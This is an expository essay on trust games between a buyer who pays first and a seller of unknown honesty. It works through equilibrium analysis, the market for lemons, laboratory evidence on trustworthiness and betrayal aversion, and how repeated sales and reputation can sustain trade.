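# Trust games with hidden seller types: why one-off trade collapses, and when reputation or noisy signals can restore it

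## The game between a buyer who pays first and a seller who may cheat

A trust game models an exchange in which one side must commit first and the other can then take advantage. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Someone who buys a used book from a stranger online, or pays a builder a deposit, is the first mover. Economists use the model to work out why some exchanges that would benefit both sides never happen, and what lets others go ahead. Much of the literature calls the first mover the trustor (or truster) and the second mover the trustee. In a sale where the buyer pays first, the buyer is the trustor and the seller is the trustee.

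A seller who already has the money may profit by shipping nothing. Some sellers would deliver anyway, but the buyer cannot tell which ones. The easiest case to start with is a seller whose motives the buyer knows.

### A sale between strangers

*Trust among Internet Traders* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) models sales on platforms such as eBay with numbers that will serve as the running example. Buyer and seller each start with 35. The seller offers an item for 35 that is worth 50 to the buyer and costs him 20 to produce, handle and ship. The buyer moves first. She can keep her 35, which ends the game, or send it to the seller. If she sends it, the seller can either ship the item or keep the money and ship nothing.

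| What happens | Buyer ends with | Seller ends with | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer does not pay | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Buyer pays, seller keeps the money | 0 | 70 | 70 |

After an honest sale, the buyer holds an item worth 50 in place of her 35, and the seller has 35 + 35 − 20 = 50. These payoffs are the cooperative benchmark. The total gain of 30 comes entirely from delivery, because the item is worth 30 more to her than it costs him. The payment only transfers money from buyer to seller, so if he cheats, their combined wealth stays at the original 70.

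Bolton and colleagues add conditions typical of such platforms. The buyer and seller have never met and will not meet again, the buyer cannot judge the seller's reliability from his name, and a lawsuit would cost too much to be a credible threat. "Not shipping" can also stand for subtler cheating, such as lying about the condition of the item.

Game theorists solve this game by working backward from the last move. Suppose the seller cares only about money and the buyer knows it. Once she has paid, he gets 50 if he ships and 70 if he doesn't, so he doesn't ship. The buyer can work this out in advance, so she knows she will end with nothing if she pays and 35 if she doesn't. She keeps her money, and each side ends with 35, although both could have had 50. This solution is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a set of plans in which every player would make their best choice at every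 point of the game, even at points that play never reaches. Here play never reaches the seller's decision, but the buyer keeps her money because of what he would do if it did.

A promise to ship does not help, since once the buyer has paid, the seller still gets 70 by cheating and only 50 by shipping. Because the buyer knows this, both are worse off, the seller by 15. The seller would do better if he could give up the option of cheating in advance. *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust* (Güth, Kliemt and Peleg, 2000) describes a binding contract as a way for a person to change his own future payoffs before the other side decides, which makes him worth trusting.

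A social dilemma is a situation in which each person's sensible choice leaves everybody worse off than they could have been. In the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate, and each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. James (2001), in *The Trust Paradox*, treats the trust game as a one-sided variation in which only the second player, the seller, has a dominant strategy to cheat. The buyer wants to pay a seller who will ship (50 against 35) and avoid one who will not (0 against 35), and she cannot exploit anybody. A remedy therefore need only act on the seller, or on what the buyer believes about him.

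### Three earlier versions

Dasgupta's *Trust as a Commodity* (1988), one of three works from the 1980s and 1990s that gave the game its usual forms, describes the purchase of a car. As *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) explains, a reliable car is worth 1 to the buyer, the price is a fraction of that, and the salesman earns more by handing over a lemon, which is worth nothing to her. Dasgupta already assumed that some people are honest and others dishonest, and he treated a good reputation as an asset in which both kinds would invest.

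In the game Kreps describes in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, neither player gets anything if the first declines to trust the second. If the first player trusts, the second can honour the trust, and each gets $10, or abuse it, which brings the second player $15 and costs the first $5. Kreps wanted to explain how a firm's name can carry a reputation that outlasts the people who run it. The paper dates from a conference in Japan in July 1984 but came out in English only in 1990, as Itoh (2016) recounts in *A Retrospective*. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi point out that the players rank the outcomes in the same order in Kreps's game and Dasgupta's car sale, though the two look different. The same ranking holds in the running example.

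Most researchers now use "the trust game" to mean the investment game of Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe (1995). The first mover has $10 and chooses how much of it to send, the experimenters triple that amount, and the second mover chooses how much to return. EconPort (2006), a website for teaching economics, gives an example in which both players start with $10 and the first sends everything, which leaves her with $0 and the second mover with $40. Any return between $10 and $30 then leaves neither player worse off than at the start. But a second mover who cares only about money returns nothing, and a first mover who foresees this sends nothing.

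In the investment game, the money grows as soon as the first mover sends it, and the return only divides it up. A generous first mover might therefore send money without expecting any back, as Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi note, so a transfer is not clear evidence of trust. In the sale, the gain arises only when the seller delivers. Paying a cheat does not increase the total and makes the division less equal, and Bolton and colleagues conclude that a buyer's only plausible reason to pay is a strong enough belief that the seller will ship. In laboratory experiments, Deck (2025) found that first movers trusted less often when trusting did not itself create a gain, but second movers who were trusted cooperated more often.

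### A seller of unknown type

So far the buyer has known that the seller wants only money, but real sellers vary. An honest type delivers even when cheating would bring him more money, while an opportunist cheats whenever it pays. Güth and colleagues make room for honest types by separating the money a person receives from his payoff, which is how much he values the outcome overall. A cheating seller gets 70 in money, but guilt, or a rule he believes in, may reduce his payoff. If it does so by more than 20, cheating is worth less to him than the 50 he gets by delivering, so he delivers. He does the same whether the reduction is 21 or 200, so two types are enough to represent the whole range.

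A buyer who does not know the seller's type does not know the seller's payoffs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, complained that game theorists had almost completely avoided such situations, and he blamed an infinite regress of beliefs. The buyer's choice depends on what she thinks the seller wants, the seller's choice may depend on what he thinks she thinks he wants, and so on.

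Harsanyi added an imaginary lottery at the start of the game, in which chance draws each player's type. Everyone knows the odds, but each player sees only part of the result, typically his own type. In Harsanyi's terms, this turns a game of incomplete information, where some player does not know the rules, into a game of imperfect information, where everyone knows the rules but some player has not seen every earlier move. Game theorists already had tools for games of imperfect information.

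In the sale, the lottery only needs to determine the seller's type, because the buyer's own honesty doesn't affect the outcome. It picks an honest type with probability q, the share of honest types among sellers, and an opportunist with probability 1 − q. The lottery represents the buyer's chance meeting with one seller out of many. Her prior is the probability she gives to his being honest before she learns anything about him in particular. Every buyer is assumed to know q, which is a lot to expect of a newcomer to a market. Harsanyi's construction relies on probabilities that all players share, and he had to extend the theory separately to players whose beliefs cannot be derived from shared probabilities.

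Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a prior given new evidence. Suppose that 60 of every 100 sellers are honest and the other 40 are opportunists, and that 80 per cent of the honest sellers and 40 per cent of the opportunists post a photograph of the item. Then 48 honest sellers and 16 opportunists post one, so a seller with a photograph is honest with probability 48/64, or 0.75. Of the 36 sellers without a photograph, 12 are honest, so the probability for them is one third.

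Those percentages depend on what sellers choose to do, and sellers may choose differently when they notice that photographs bring in customers. If all 100 posted one, 60 of the photographs would come from honest sellers and the buyer would have learned nothing. A solution to the game therefore needs beliefs and behavior that are consistent with each other. The usual one is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of plans and beliefs in which each player's plan is the best available at every point, given that player's beliefs and the other's plan. The beliefs must follow from the prior and the plans by Bayes' rule, except after a move that no plan calls for, where the rule does not apply. The theorist has some freedom in choosing beliefs after such a move, so one game can have several equilibria.

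When the buyer has no evidence about the individual seller, the solution is short. Honest types ship and opportunists do not. Both want her money, since 50 and 70 both exceed 35, so an offer to sell tells her nothing and her belief stays at q. If she pays, she ends with 50 with probability q and with nothing otherwise, which is 50q on average. If she does not pay, she has 35 for certain. She should pay when

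50q > 35, that is, when q > 0.7.

This value, 0.7, is the break-even share of honest sellers. If 80 of 100 sellers are honest, paying brings a buyer 40 on average, so buyers pay even though they lose everything in one purchase out of five. If only 60 are honest, paying brings 30 on average, and a careful buyer keeps her money. All the sellers then stay at 35, including the 60 who would have shipped.

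The break-even share of honest sellers is the price divided by what the item is worth to the buyer, 35/50 = 0.7. At a price of 25, buyers would pay if more than half the sellers were honest. In Güth and colleagues' general form of the game, each side gets s without trade and r after honest trade, a cheated buyer gets 0, the cheating seller gets 1, and 0 < s < r < 1. A buyer who knows nothing about the individual seller, only the share q of honest sellers, pays if qr + (1 − q) · 0 > s, or q > s/r. Dividing every payoff in the running example by 70 gives s = 1/2 and r = 5/7, so s/r is again 0.7. In Kreps's game, adding 5 to each payoff and dividing by 20 gives s = 1/4 and r = 3/4, so the break-even share is one third. Rescaling the payoffs in this way does not change which options the players prefer.

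The rule assumes a buyer who cares only about her average payoff. Bolton and colleagues show how it changes for a buyer who also dislikes unequal payoffs. In their formula, a player's utility is her own payoff minus a multiple of the squared difference between the two players' payoffs. If the seller cheats, that difference is 70. With a multiple of 0.002, being cheated lowers the buyer's utility by 9.8 in addition to the 35 she loses, so she buys only if the chance of delivery is at least about 0.75.

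### Hidden type and hidden action

When the buyer pays, she cannot see what kind of seller she has met (his type) or what he will do with her money (his action). The hidden action creates moral hazard, the temptation to cheat after being paid, and the hidden type creates adverse selection, the tendency of bad sellers to crowd out good ones when buyers cannot tell them apart.

If every seller is an opportunist, no trade takes place. More information about sellers would not help, because the buyer already knows that any seller would cheat. Lowering the payoff from cheating would help. If a cheat faced a certain penalty of more than 20, his payoff of 70 would fall below the 50 he gets from shipping, and he would ship out of self-interest. James states the same condition for a contract enforced by a third party, where the punishment must exceed the extra profit from exploitation. With such a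 penalty, the buyer need not care which type of seller she has met.

In the market with 60 honest sellers in 100 and no penalties, trade with honest sellers fails only because buyers can't tell which sellers are honest. A buyer who could see each seller's type would pay the honest ones and refuse the rest, averaging 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 35 = 44 instead of 35. The opportunists would still make no sales, because they would still cheat anyone who paid them.

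Whether a seller counts as honest depends partly on how much he can gain by cheating. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, quotes Dasgupta, who distinguishes a person's general disposition from the incentives of the occasion and notes that some incentives would make even a trustworthy person cheat. A seller who finds cheating as unpleasant as losing 30 is an honest type when cheating brings an extra 20, as in the running example, and an opportunist when it brings an extra 40. The share q therefore describes sellers who face a particular temptation, and a buyer who learned it from sales of used books cannot safely assume it is the same for used cars.

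## Why trade with unknown sellers collapses, and whether ordinary honesty can prevent it

When fewer than 70% of sellers are honest, buyers in the running example keep their money, and honest sellers lose sales because too many others would cheat. No single seller can fix this by being honest. Güth and Kliemt (2004), in *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net*, consider markets with so many traders that nobody can keep track of everyone else's conduct. One seller's conduct there matters a great deal to his customer but has almost no effect on how much buyers trust sellers in general.

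### How an honest majority wears away

When the share of honest sellers starts above the break-even level, every buyer buys, but each sale earns an opportunist 70 and an honest seller 50. Güth and Kliemt, who first modelled the consequences in 1994, assume that whichever type earns more money becomes more common, so the share of honest sellers falls.

They compare this with economist Armen Alchian's 1950 argument about firms. Competition drives out less profitable firms whatever their managers intend, so a firm can survive by doing profitable things for reasons other than profit. An honest seller may be content with his 50 because guilt would have spoiled the 70. But if earnings determine who expands, who gives up and whom beginners copy, his contentment does not stop less honest sellers from displacing him. In what Güth and Kliemt call the indirect evolutionary approach, people choose according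 to their feelings, and their earnings determine which feelings spread.

Suppose that 80 of 100 sellers are honest. They earn 80 × 50 = 4,000, and the opportunists earn 20 × 70 = 1,400. If each type's share of sellers in the next round equals its share of these earnings, the honest share falls to 4,000/5,400, or 74 per cent. One round later it is 67 per cent, and buying stops. Proportional growth is a convenient rule, but Güth and Kliemt note that the honest share falls under any plausible rule that links higher earnings to a larger share. In their version, people buy half the time and sell half the time. This does not help the honest, because both types know q, buy equally often and do equally well as buyers.

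Once buying stops, everyone earns 35 and the honest share falls further only because of mistakes. If one buyer in 100 pays by mistake, an honest seller averages 35.15 and an opportunist 35.35. This difference of 0.20 is a hundredth of what it was when everyone was buying, so the decline is slow, but honest sellers still disappear in the long run. The argument changes only if buyers can tell the types apart, at least roughly.

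The assumption that money governs the mix of types is questionable. Honest sellers in a busy market earn 15 more than they would without trade, so they have no reason to leave. Their share can therefore fall only through honest people turning dishonest or through new arrivals, and new arrivals seem the likelier cause. Entering the market is worth 35 to an opportunist and only 15 to an honest seller, so a market open to anyone will tend to attract opportunists faster. Where entry is difficult, and people get their scruples from their upbringing and keep them whatever they earn, an honest majority could last a long time. Güth and Kliemt suspected that eBay had been lucky to begin with many honest traders. They thought buyers had grown careless because they met so few cheats, and that this carelessness would in time make cheating more common.

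### The market for lemons

George Akerlof described a related collapse in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), where a lemon is a bad used car. The owner of a car knows its quality, but the buyer knows only the mix of cars on offer. Suppose there are equal numbers of three grades, worth 60, 40 and 20 to buyers and 50, 32 and 10 to their owners, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Buyers who cannot tell the grades apart will pay no more than the average value of 40, and at that price the owners of the best cars withdraw. The remaining cars are worth 30 on average, so the price drops to 30 or less and the owners of the middle grade withdraw too, leaving only the worst cars to be sold. Rivero Wildemauwe (2023) analyzes a version with two grades in *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*. When buyers in that version expect low quality on average, either the good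 sellers leave or nobody trades.

In both Akerlof's market and the running example, buyers judge each seller by the average, so bad sellers hurt good ones. Akerlof's market has only adverse selection, because the owner of a lemon does nothing to the car after the sale. The running example adds moral hazard, because an opportunist takes the buyer's money and ships nothing. Owners of good cars leave Akerlof's market because the price has fallen too low for them, whereas honest sellers in the running example would still sell at 35, but buyers stay away.

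That last difference comes from holding the price at 35. If 60 sellers in 100 are honest, a buyer would break even at a price of 30, and an honest seller, whose costs are 20, would still gain 10. Cheating would be no more tempting, since a seller who ships nothing saves the same 20 at any price. A price cut can therefore rescue some trade that fails at 35. But buyers will pay at most 50q. When q is below 0.4, that is less than the 20 an honest seller needs to cover his costs, so the honest sellers would withdraw, like the owners of the good cars.

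### Why some sellers ship anyway

On the opposing view, a large share of sellers are honest to begin with, because many people deliver even when nothing forces them to. Economists have proposed several motives. A seller may dislike ending up with much more than the buyer (fairness), want to repay her for trusting him (reciprocity), or prefer the outcome with the larger total payoff (efficiency). He may also feel guilty about disappointing her, or follow a moral rule.

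Bolton and colleagues ran three one-off games in the classroom to find out which of the first three motives matters most. Each game had at most 30 sellers and 30 buyers, and each student played only one game in one role. Sellers had to say in advance whether they would ship if the buyer paid. Ten points were worth one euro, and the experimenters paid half of the pairs, chosen at random.

| Game | Seller ships (buyer, seller) | Seller keeps the money (buyer, seller) | Sellers willing to ship | Buyers who pay |
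|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 50, 50 | 0, 70 | 37% | 27% |
| Buyer gets an extra 70 in every case | 120, 50 | 70, 70 | 7% | 46% |
| Chance decides whether the buyer pays | 50, 50 | 0, 70 | 33% | none to decide |

In the second game the buyer is rich. Her payment is as kind as before and shipping still adds 30 to the total, so a seller who cares about reciprocity or efficiency has the same reasons to ship. But a seller who cares about fairness has no reason to, because keeping the money leaves both sides with 70. Only two of the 30 sellers (7 per cent) were willing to ship, down from 37 per cent in the first game. In the third game the buyer makes no choice, so the seller has no kindness to repay, yet the share willing to ship was close to that in the first game. Bolton and colleagues conclude that fairness is the main reason sellers ship. Groups of 30 are too small to rule out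 a modest effect of reciprocity, but the drop between the first two games is hard to attribute to chance.

Buyers paid more often in the second game, where they had almost no chance of getting the item. Some apparently wanted to equalize the payoffs, because paying changed them from 105 for the buyer and 35 for the seller to 70 each.

This kind of honesty is fragile because it depends on who seems better off. A seller who believes his customers are richer than he is could keep their money and consider the result fair. The share q would then depend on how rich the buyers seem, as well as on the size of the temptation.

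The case that guilt motivates honesty rests on experiments in which people who believed that others expected them to deliver were more likely to do so. But Adriani and Sonderegger (2013), in *Trust, Trustworthiness and the Consensus Effect*, note that honest people tend to assume others think as they do, so they will believe that buyers expect honesty even if guilt plays no part in their decision. Ellingsen and colleagues found in 2010 that this projection accounted for a significant share of what had looked like guilt.

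Rivero Wildemauwe makes the strongest theoretical case for moral commitment. In the model, people decide how they would act as a buyer and as a seller before they know which they will be. Each gives some weight to what she would earn if the other person followed the same strategy, an idea that goes back to Kant. A trader who reasons this way will not ask a price that she would refuse to pay herself. Where every sale creates value, even a slight moral concern restores all the trade that adverse selection had destroyed. Where some sales destroy value, the concern has to be strong. Ordinary altruism has to be fairly strong in either case. The model does not cover markets with opportunists, who have no moral concern, because it assumes that every trader has the same degree of it.

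### How much honesty experiments find

Psychologists have measured much higher rates of honesty than 37 per cent. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, describe two studies in which the first mover could keep $5 or pass it on, in which case the second mover received $20 and could return $10 or keep everything. The share of second movers willing to return the money was 79 per cent in the first study and 90 per cent in the second. Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, in *Trust as a personal resource*, put the average over many such games at roughly 75 per cent.

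The gap may arise because the money in the $5 game quadruples on its way to the second mover, who may see it as a windfall to share. In the sale the payment does not grow, and the seller has to spend 20 of his own to deliver. Evidence from the investment game fits this explanation. In *Trust games*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of 162 experiments with more than 23,000 people, Johnson and Mislin (2011) found that second movers sent back less when the experimenters multiplied the first mover's money by less. A smaller temptation to cheat cannot explain the gap, because cheating doubles the second mover's money in the $5 game, from $10 to $20, but adds only two fifths in the running example, from 50 to 70.

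Johnson and Mislin also found that second movers returned less if they were students or played both roles. Bolton and colleagues ran their games in a classroom, which may have lowered their figure a little. Privacy might matter too, since nobody watches an online seller pack a parcel, but the findings conflict. Dunning and colleagues found that second movers honored trust less often when their decisions were completely private, while Johnson and Mislin found no significant effect from procedures that hide people's choices even from the experimenters.

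A seller's sex probably does not help a buyer judge whether the seller is honest. *Sex differences in trust and trustworthiness*, a meta-analysis by Van Den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, combined 174 results from trust games. Men trusted somewhat more than women, but the two did not differ significantly in trustworthiness.

These experiments therefore don't establish a single value of q, because small changes to the payoffs and the setting move it from well below 0.7 to well above it.

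### Buyers who expect too little and buyers who fear betrayal

Trade can fail even when a large share of sellers are honest, if buyers underestimate that share. In the two studies with $5, first movers expected only 45 and 59 per cent of second movers to return the money. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that underestimates of 20 to 30 per cent are typical, and found the same pattern in all 51 seminars they ran with senior managers of an international bank.

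One explanation for buyers' excessive distrust is one-sided feedback. A buyer who pays a cheat finds out, but a buyer who refuses an honest seller never learns what that seller would have done. In one experiment, participants watched videos of 56 people and decided whether to send each one money. Some participants learned after every decision whether the person was trustworthy, and their estimates became accurate. Others learned this only about people to whom they had sent money, and they remained too pessimistic. A market with 80 honest sellers in 100 could fail for the same reason. If buyers believe that only 55 are honest, they expect paying to be worth 27.5 on average when it is really worth 40, and since nobody pays, nobody discovers the error.

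Buyers may also dislike being cheated for reasons beyond the money. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, compared two versions of a gamble. The first mover could take $10 for certain or gamble on getting $15, with $8 if the gamble failed. Someone interested only in the average payoff should gamble if the chance of success is at least 2/7, or about 0.29. In one version, a second participant decided the outcome and received $15 for a fair choice or $22 for a selfish one. In the other, a draw from an urn decided the outcome, and the second participant received the same sums.

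The experimenters asked each first mover for the lowest chance of success at which she would gamble. They carried out the gamble only if the true chance was at least that high, so nobody could gain by misstating the figure. The answers averaged 0.32 when an urn decided the outcome and 0.54 when a person did. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call the difference betrayal aversion, meaning that a loss hurts more when somebody has chosen to inflict it. Only nine of the 31 second movers who had the choice were willing to be fair.

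Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, repeated the experiment in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey. Across these countries and the United States, the chance people required was 0.15 higher when a person decided the outcome. The difference was positive in all six countries and statistically significant in all but Brazil and China.

They also give a formula that makes it possible to apply the result to the running example. It expresses the pain of betrayal as a fraction of the difference between the good and the bad outcome. For the American rise from 0.32 to 0.54, that fraction is a little under one half. In the running example the difference between a delivered item and nothing is 50, so if the pain grows in proportion to the stakes, being cheated costs the buyer about 24 in addition to her money. She should then pay only if

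50q − 24(1 − q) > 35, that is, when q is above about 0.8.

Betrayal aversion would thus raise the break-even share from 0.7 to 0.8.

*Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* (Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues, 2020) reports no sign of betrayal aversion. The study asked 841 people to choose in trust games and in lotteries, and made sure that they thought their chances were about equal in both. Participants were more willing to risk money on a person than on a lottery. Dunning and colleagues had seen something similar in the two $5 studies. Based on people's own estimates of their partner's honesty and the odds they demanded in a lottery, only 30 per cent should have trusted, but 64 and 56 per cent did. Dunning and colleagues explain this by a norm of politeness, under which refusing to trust someone calls that person's character into question.

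Part of the disagreement may come from the questions, because stating a minimum acceptable chance is a different task from deciding whether to hand over $5. It also matters whether the politeness norm applies to shopping. Dunning and colleagues gave the same people a trust game and a game with the same payoffs in which both sides moved at once. In the trust game 63 and 56 per cent took the risk, compared with 31 and 36 per cent in the other game. People who read the instructions compared the trust game to favors and gifts, and the other game to gambling and competition. A buyer who passes over one of many offers on a website insults nobody, so she may treat her purchase more like a bet. Only 27 per cent of the buyers in the classroom sale paid.

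Generous buyers would not stop the share of honest sellers from falling. If people buy out of politeness when only half of sellers are honest, opportunists keep earning 70, and the honest share continues to fall after cautious buyers would have stopped buying.

### Honest buyers who expect honesty

In Güth and Kliemt's account, honest sellers become rarer because both types are equally good at buying. Adriani and Sonderegger question that assumption. If nobody knows exactly what share of people are honest, q, then a person's own type is evidence about everyone else's, since she is one member of the population. Psychologists call the tendency to expect others to resemble oneself the consensus effect, and it can be rational. If all values of q seem equally likely at first, an honest buyer should put the chance that a seller is honest at 2/3, and an opportunist should put it at 1/3.

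In the model, each buyer also sees one piece of outside evidence, which is favorable with probability q. Honest buyers with favorable evidence put the chance that the seller is honest at 3/4, and opportunists with unfavorable evidence put it at 1/4. Honest buyers with unfavorable evidence and opportunists with favorable evidence put it at 1/2. With a break-even share of 0.7, only honest buyers with favorable evidence buy.

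In this model, honest people buy from sellers at random, but they buy more often than others do, and if most sellers are honest, those extra purchases make money. The profit may offset what honest people forgo when they sell. Adriani and Sonderegger cite some support for both parts of the argument. Engelmann and Strobel found that the consensus effect vanished when people learned how others in their group had actually behaved, which suggests that it comes from missing information. Butler and colleagues found that trustworthy people trusted more, so others cheated them more often, but they also took fuller advantage of good opportunities.

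In the published version, Adriani and Sonderegger (2015) give an example in which a buyer gains 5 from an honest sale and loses 2 if cheated, while cheating brings the seller an extra 1. Honest people always buy, and opportunists buy only after favorable evidence. The population settles at two-thirds honest. If the honest share rises above that, favorable evidence becomes so common that opportunists buy nearly as often as honest people, and the honest lose their advantage. If the share falls slightly, the advantage returns, but if it falls below one half, honesty dies out because too many purchases are from cheats.

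The running example is much less favorable. The best case for honest people is one in which nearly all sellers are honest, honest buyers always buy, and opportunists never buy. Even then, an honest person gains 15 more than an opportunist as a buyer but earns 20 less as a seller, and so falls behind. With fewer honest sellers, the shortfall is larger. Under the same assumptions about evidence, with the price at 35 and the seller's costs at 20, a stable mixture would require the item to be worth at least 128 to the buyer, compared with 50 in the running example.

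The model also implies that partial law enforcement can reduce honesty for some payoffs. If the authorities prevent some of the cheating, opportunists become less cautious and buy more often. Honest people can then lose the advantage that kept them in the population.

### How far honesty carries a sale

At the classroom shipping rate of 37 per cent, a buyer who pays 35 gets back 18.5 on average. Bolton and colleagues found no shipping rate much above half the 70 per cent buyers need to break even in any of their one-off games, and when strangers traded for 30 rounds, buying dwindled. A lower price would not have saved these sales, because even at the lowest price that covers an honest seller's costs, buyers need a shipping rate of 40 per cent to break even.

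A price cut would probably reduce the 37 per cent as well. At a price of 35, shipping gives the buyer and seller equal payoffs. At a price of 20, shipping leaves the seller with 35 and the buyer with 65, and keeping the money leaves them with 55 and 15. Both outcomes are unequal, so a fair-minded seller has much less reason to ship. In the formula Bolton and colleagues use for the dislike of unequal payoffs, his dislike would have to be seven times as strong for him to ship at 20 as at 35.

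If sellers were as honest as the second movers in the $5 games, a buyer would average between 37.5 and 45, and strangers could trade without further safeguards. But the margin is narrow. If 15 opportunists joined a market with 80 honest sellers in 100, the honest share would fall below the 0.7 needed for trade. If buyers were as averse to betrayal as the Americans in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment, a single new opportunist would be enough to stop trade.

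Honesty sustains trade more easily when the buyer has much to gain and little to lose. For trust to be profitable on average, only half of second movers need to be honest in the $5 games, and only a third in Kreps's game, where even the classroom rate of 37 per cent would be enough. Selling an item worth 50 for 35 requires about twice as much honesty as Bolton and colleagues found.

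## The case for reputation: repeated sales and shared records

In the classroom sale, the seller met his buyer once, and no later customer could learn what he had done. Most sellers hope to sell again. If the next buyer knows how earlier sales went, a seller who keeps the money without delivering loses customers, and the prospect of losing them can make even an opportunist deliver. This argument is strongest when every buyer sees a complete and accurate record of the seller's past sales, and weaker when records are noisy, short or editable. For now, we assume that every buyer sees a complete and accurate record.

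### Sales without end

Suppose the seller in the running example makes an endless series of sales, and buyers pay as long as his record is clean. If he ever keeps the money, nobody buys from him again. Cheating earns him 70 instead of 50, a gain of 20. In every later period he earns 35 instead of 50, a loss of 15 each time.

How much those losses matter to him depends on his discount factor δ, the weight he gives to the next sale relative to this one. The next loss counts as 15δ, the one after it as 15δ², and so on, which adds up to 15δ/(1 − δ). He delivers if

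15δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 20, that is, when δ ≥ 4/7, or about 0.57.

The discount factor covers both the seller's patience and the chance of another sale. A perfectly patient seller whose business has a 4/7 chance of surviving each sale can expect 4/3 more sales, and 4/3 × 15 = 20, which is what he would gain by cheating. Someone who sells books every week and plans to continue easily meets the condition.

*The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) gives the general rule that if the price is 1 and delivery costs the seller e, he delivers when his discount factor δ is at least e. In the running example, delivery costs 20 and the price is 35, so δ must be at least 20/35, which is again 4/7. At a price of 40 the minimum falls to 1/2, and at 25 it rises to 4/5. At 20 the seller makes no profit on future sales, so they give him no reason to deliver. A price cut helps to win over doubtful buyers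 in a one-off sale, but it also reduces the profit that keeps an opportunist honest when sales are repeated.

Cabral also shows, using the example of a borrower who may run off with a loan, that the condition must hold when the gain from cheating is largest, not just on average. Suppose delivering costs the seller 10 in half of his sales and 30 in the other half, so the average is still 20. When it costs 30, cheating gains him 30, but each future sale is still worth 15 to him on average. He now needs a discount factor of at least 2/3.

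If only the cheated buyer knows what happened, the seller risks losing only her future business. *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) cites a study of eBay in which 89 per cent of encounters over five months were one-off. Even a perfectly patient seller would cheat a buyer who he thought had only a one-in-nine chance of returning. A shared record gives the seller more to lose, because every later buyer can react to how he treated this one. The record can also be word of mouth. After Vietnam's market reforms in the 1980s, traders had little help from the law, but people in the same line of business met daily in teahouses and bars to discuss which customers were reliable.

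Endlessly repeated sales make honest trade possible but don't guarantee it. If buyers expect every seller to cheat whatever his record, they never pay. A seller who did get paid would win no future sales by delivering, so he would cheat, as buyers expect. Cabral also points out that buyers in this model learn nothing about the seller's type. When they trust him, they expect him to deliver because it is profitable, whereas a reputation in the stricter sense is a belief about what kind of seller he is.

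### A last sale and a few honest sellers

Bolton and colleagues object that traders on a platform generally expect to stop at some point. The argument fails if everybody knows that the seller is an opportunist and which sale is his last. He would cheat in the last sale, having no later customers to lose, so the last buyer refuses to pay. In the sale before it, he knows that the last buyer will refuse whatever he does, so a clean record does not help him and he would cheat there too. The same reasoning rules out each earlier sale, back to the first.

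Reinhard Selten found this unravelling in a game about a chain store that might fight off new rivals in one town to frighten rivals in the next. It became known as the chain-store paradox, because most people would expect the store to fight. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt about the store's motives removes the paradox. If rivals see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store enjoys fighting, a store that hates fighting will fight early on to keep them unsure. With the payoffs in their example, rivals stay away as long as more than ten are still to come. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, reached a similar result for two players who each suspect the other might like cooperating.

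In repeated sales, the honest seller plays the same role as the store that enjoys fighting. An opportunist can pass for honest by delivering, but cheating once permanently reveals his type. As before, we can work backward from the last sale to find how long he keeps delivering.

With one sale left, an opportunist cheats if the buyer pays, so she pays only if her belief that he is honest is at least 0.7. With two sales left, suppose her belief is 0.49, so that 49 of every 100 sellers with this record are honest and 51 are opportunists. If all the opportunists delivered, the last buyer's belief would still be 0.49, so she would refuse to pay and they would have gained nothing by delivering. If they all cheated, the last buyer would know that any seller who had delivered was honest and would pay him, so any opportunist would have done better to deliver. In the stable outcome, some deliver and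 some cheat. If 21 of the 51 deliver, 49 of the 70 deliveries come from honest sellers, and a delivery raises the last buyer's belief to exactly 0.7.

A buyer with two sales left therefore receives her item 70% of the time, which is just enough to make paying worthwhile. The lowest belief at which she will pay is thus 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. With three sales left, opportunists have to keep the next buyer's belief at 0.49 or above, and the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.7³. In general, a buyer with n sales left, counting her own, pays if her belief is at least 0.7ⁿ.

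| Sales left, counting this one | Lowest belief in honesty at which a buyer pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 2.8% |
| 15 | 0.5% |

In the classroom, 37 per cent of sellers were willing to deliver. That share is too low to support trade in a single sale, but it is enough while three or more sales remain. Suppose a seller will make 15 sales and 37 per cent of sellers are honest. An opportunist delivers in each of the first 12, and buyers expect this and pay. Since both types act alike, buyers still put the chance that the seller is honest at 37 per cent. The last three sales go as follows, as long as the seller has never cheated and no buyer has refused him.

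| Sale | Buyer's belief that he is honest | Chance that she pays | Chance that an opportunist delivers if paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13th | 37% | 100% | 61% |
| 14th | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| 15th | 70% | 57% | 0% |

The 57 per cent is 4/7 again. A buyer in the 14th or 15th sale is indifferent between paying and refusing, so she can choose at random, but her probability of paying must keep the opportunist indifferent too. He gives up 20 by delivering in the 14th sale in return for a 4/7 chance of cheating the last buyer, which would bring him 35 more than no sale. If a buyer refuses, later buyers learn nothing new about the seller, and they need more confidence in him than she did, so they refuse too. A seller who discounts the future follows the same pattern if his discount factor is at least 4/7, except that buyers near the end must pay more often to keep him willing to deliver.

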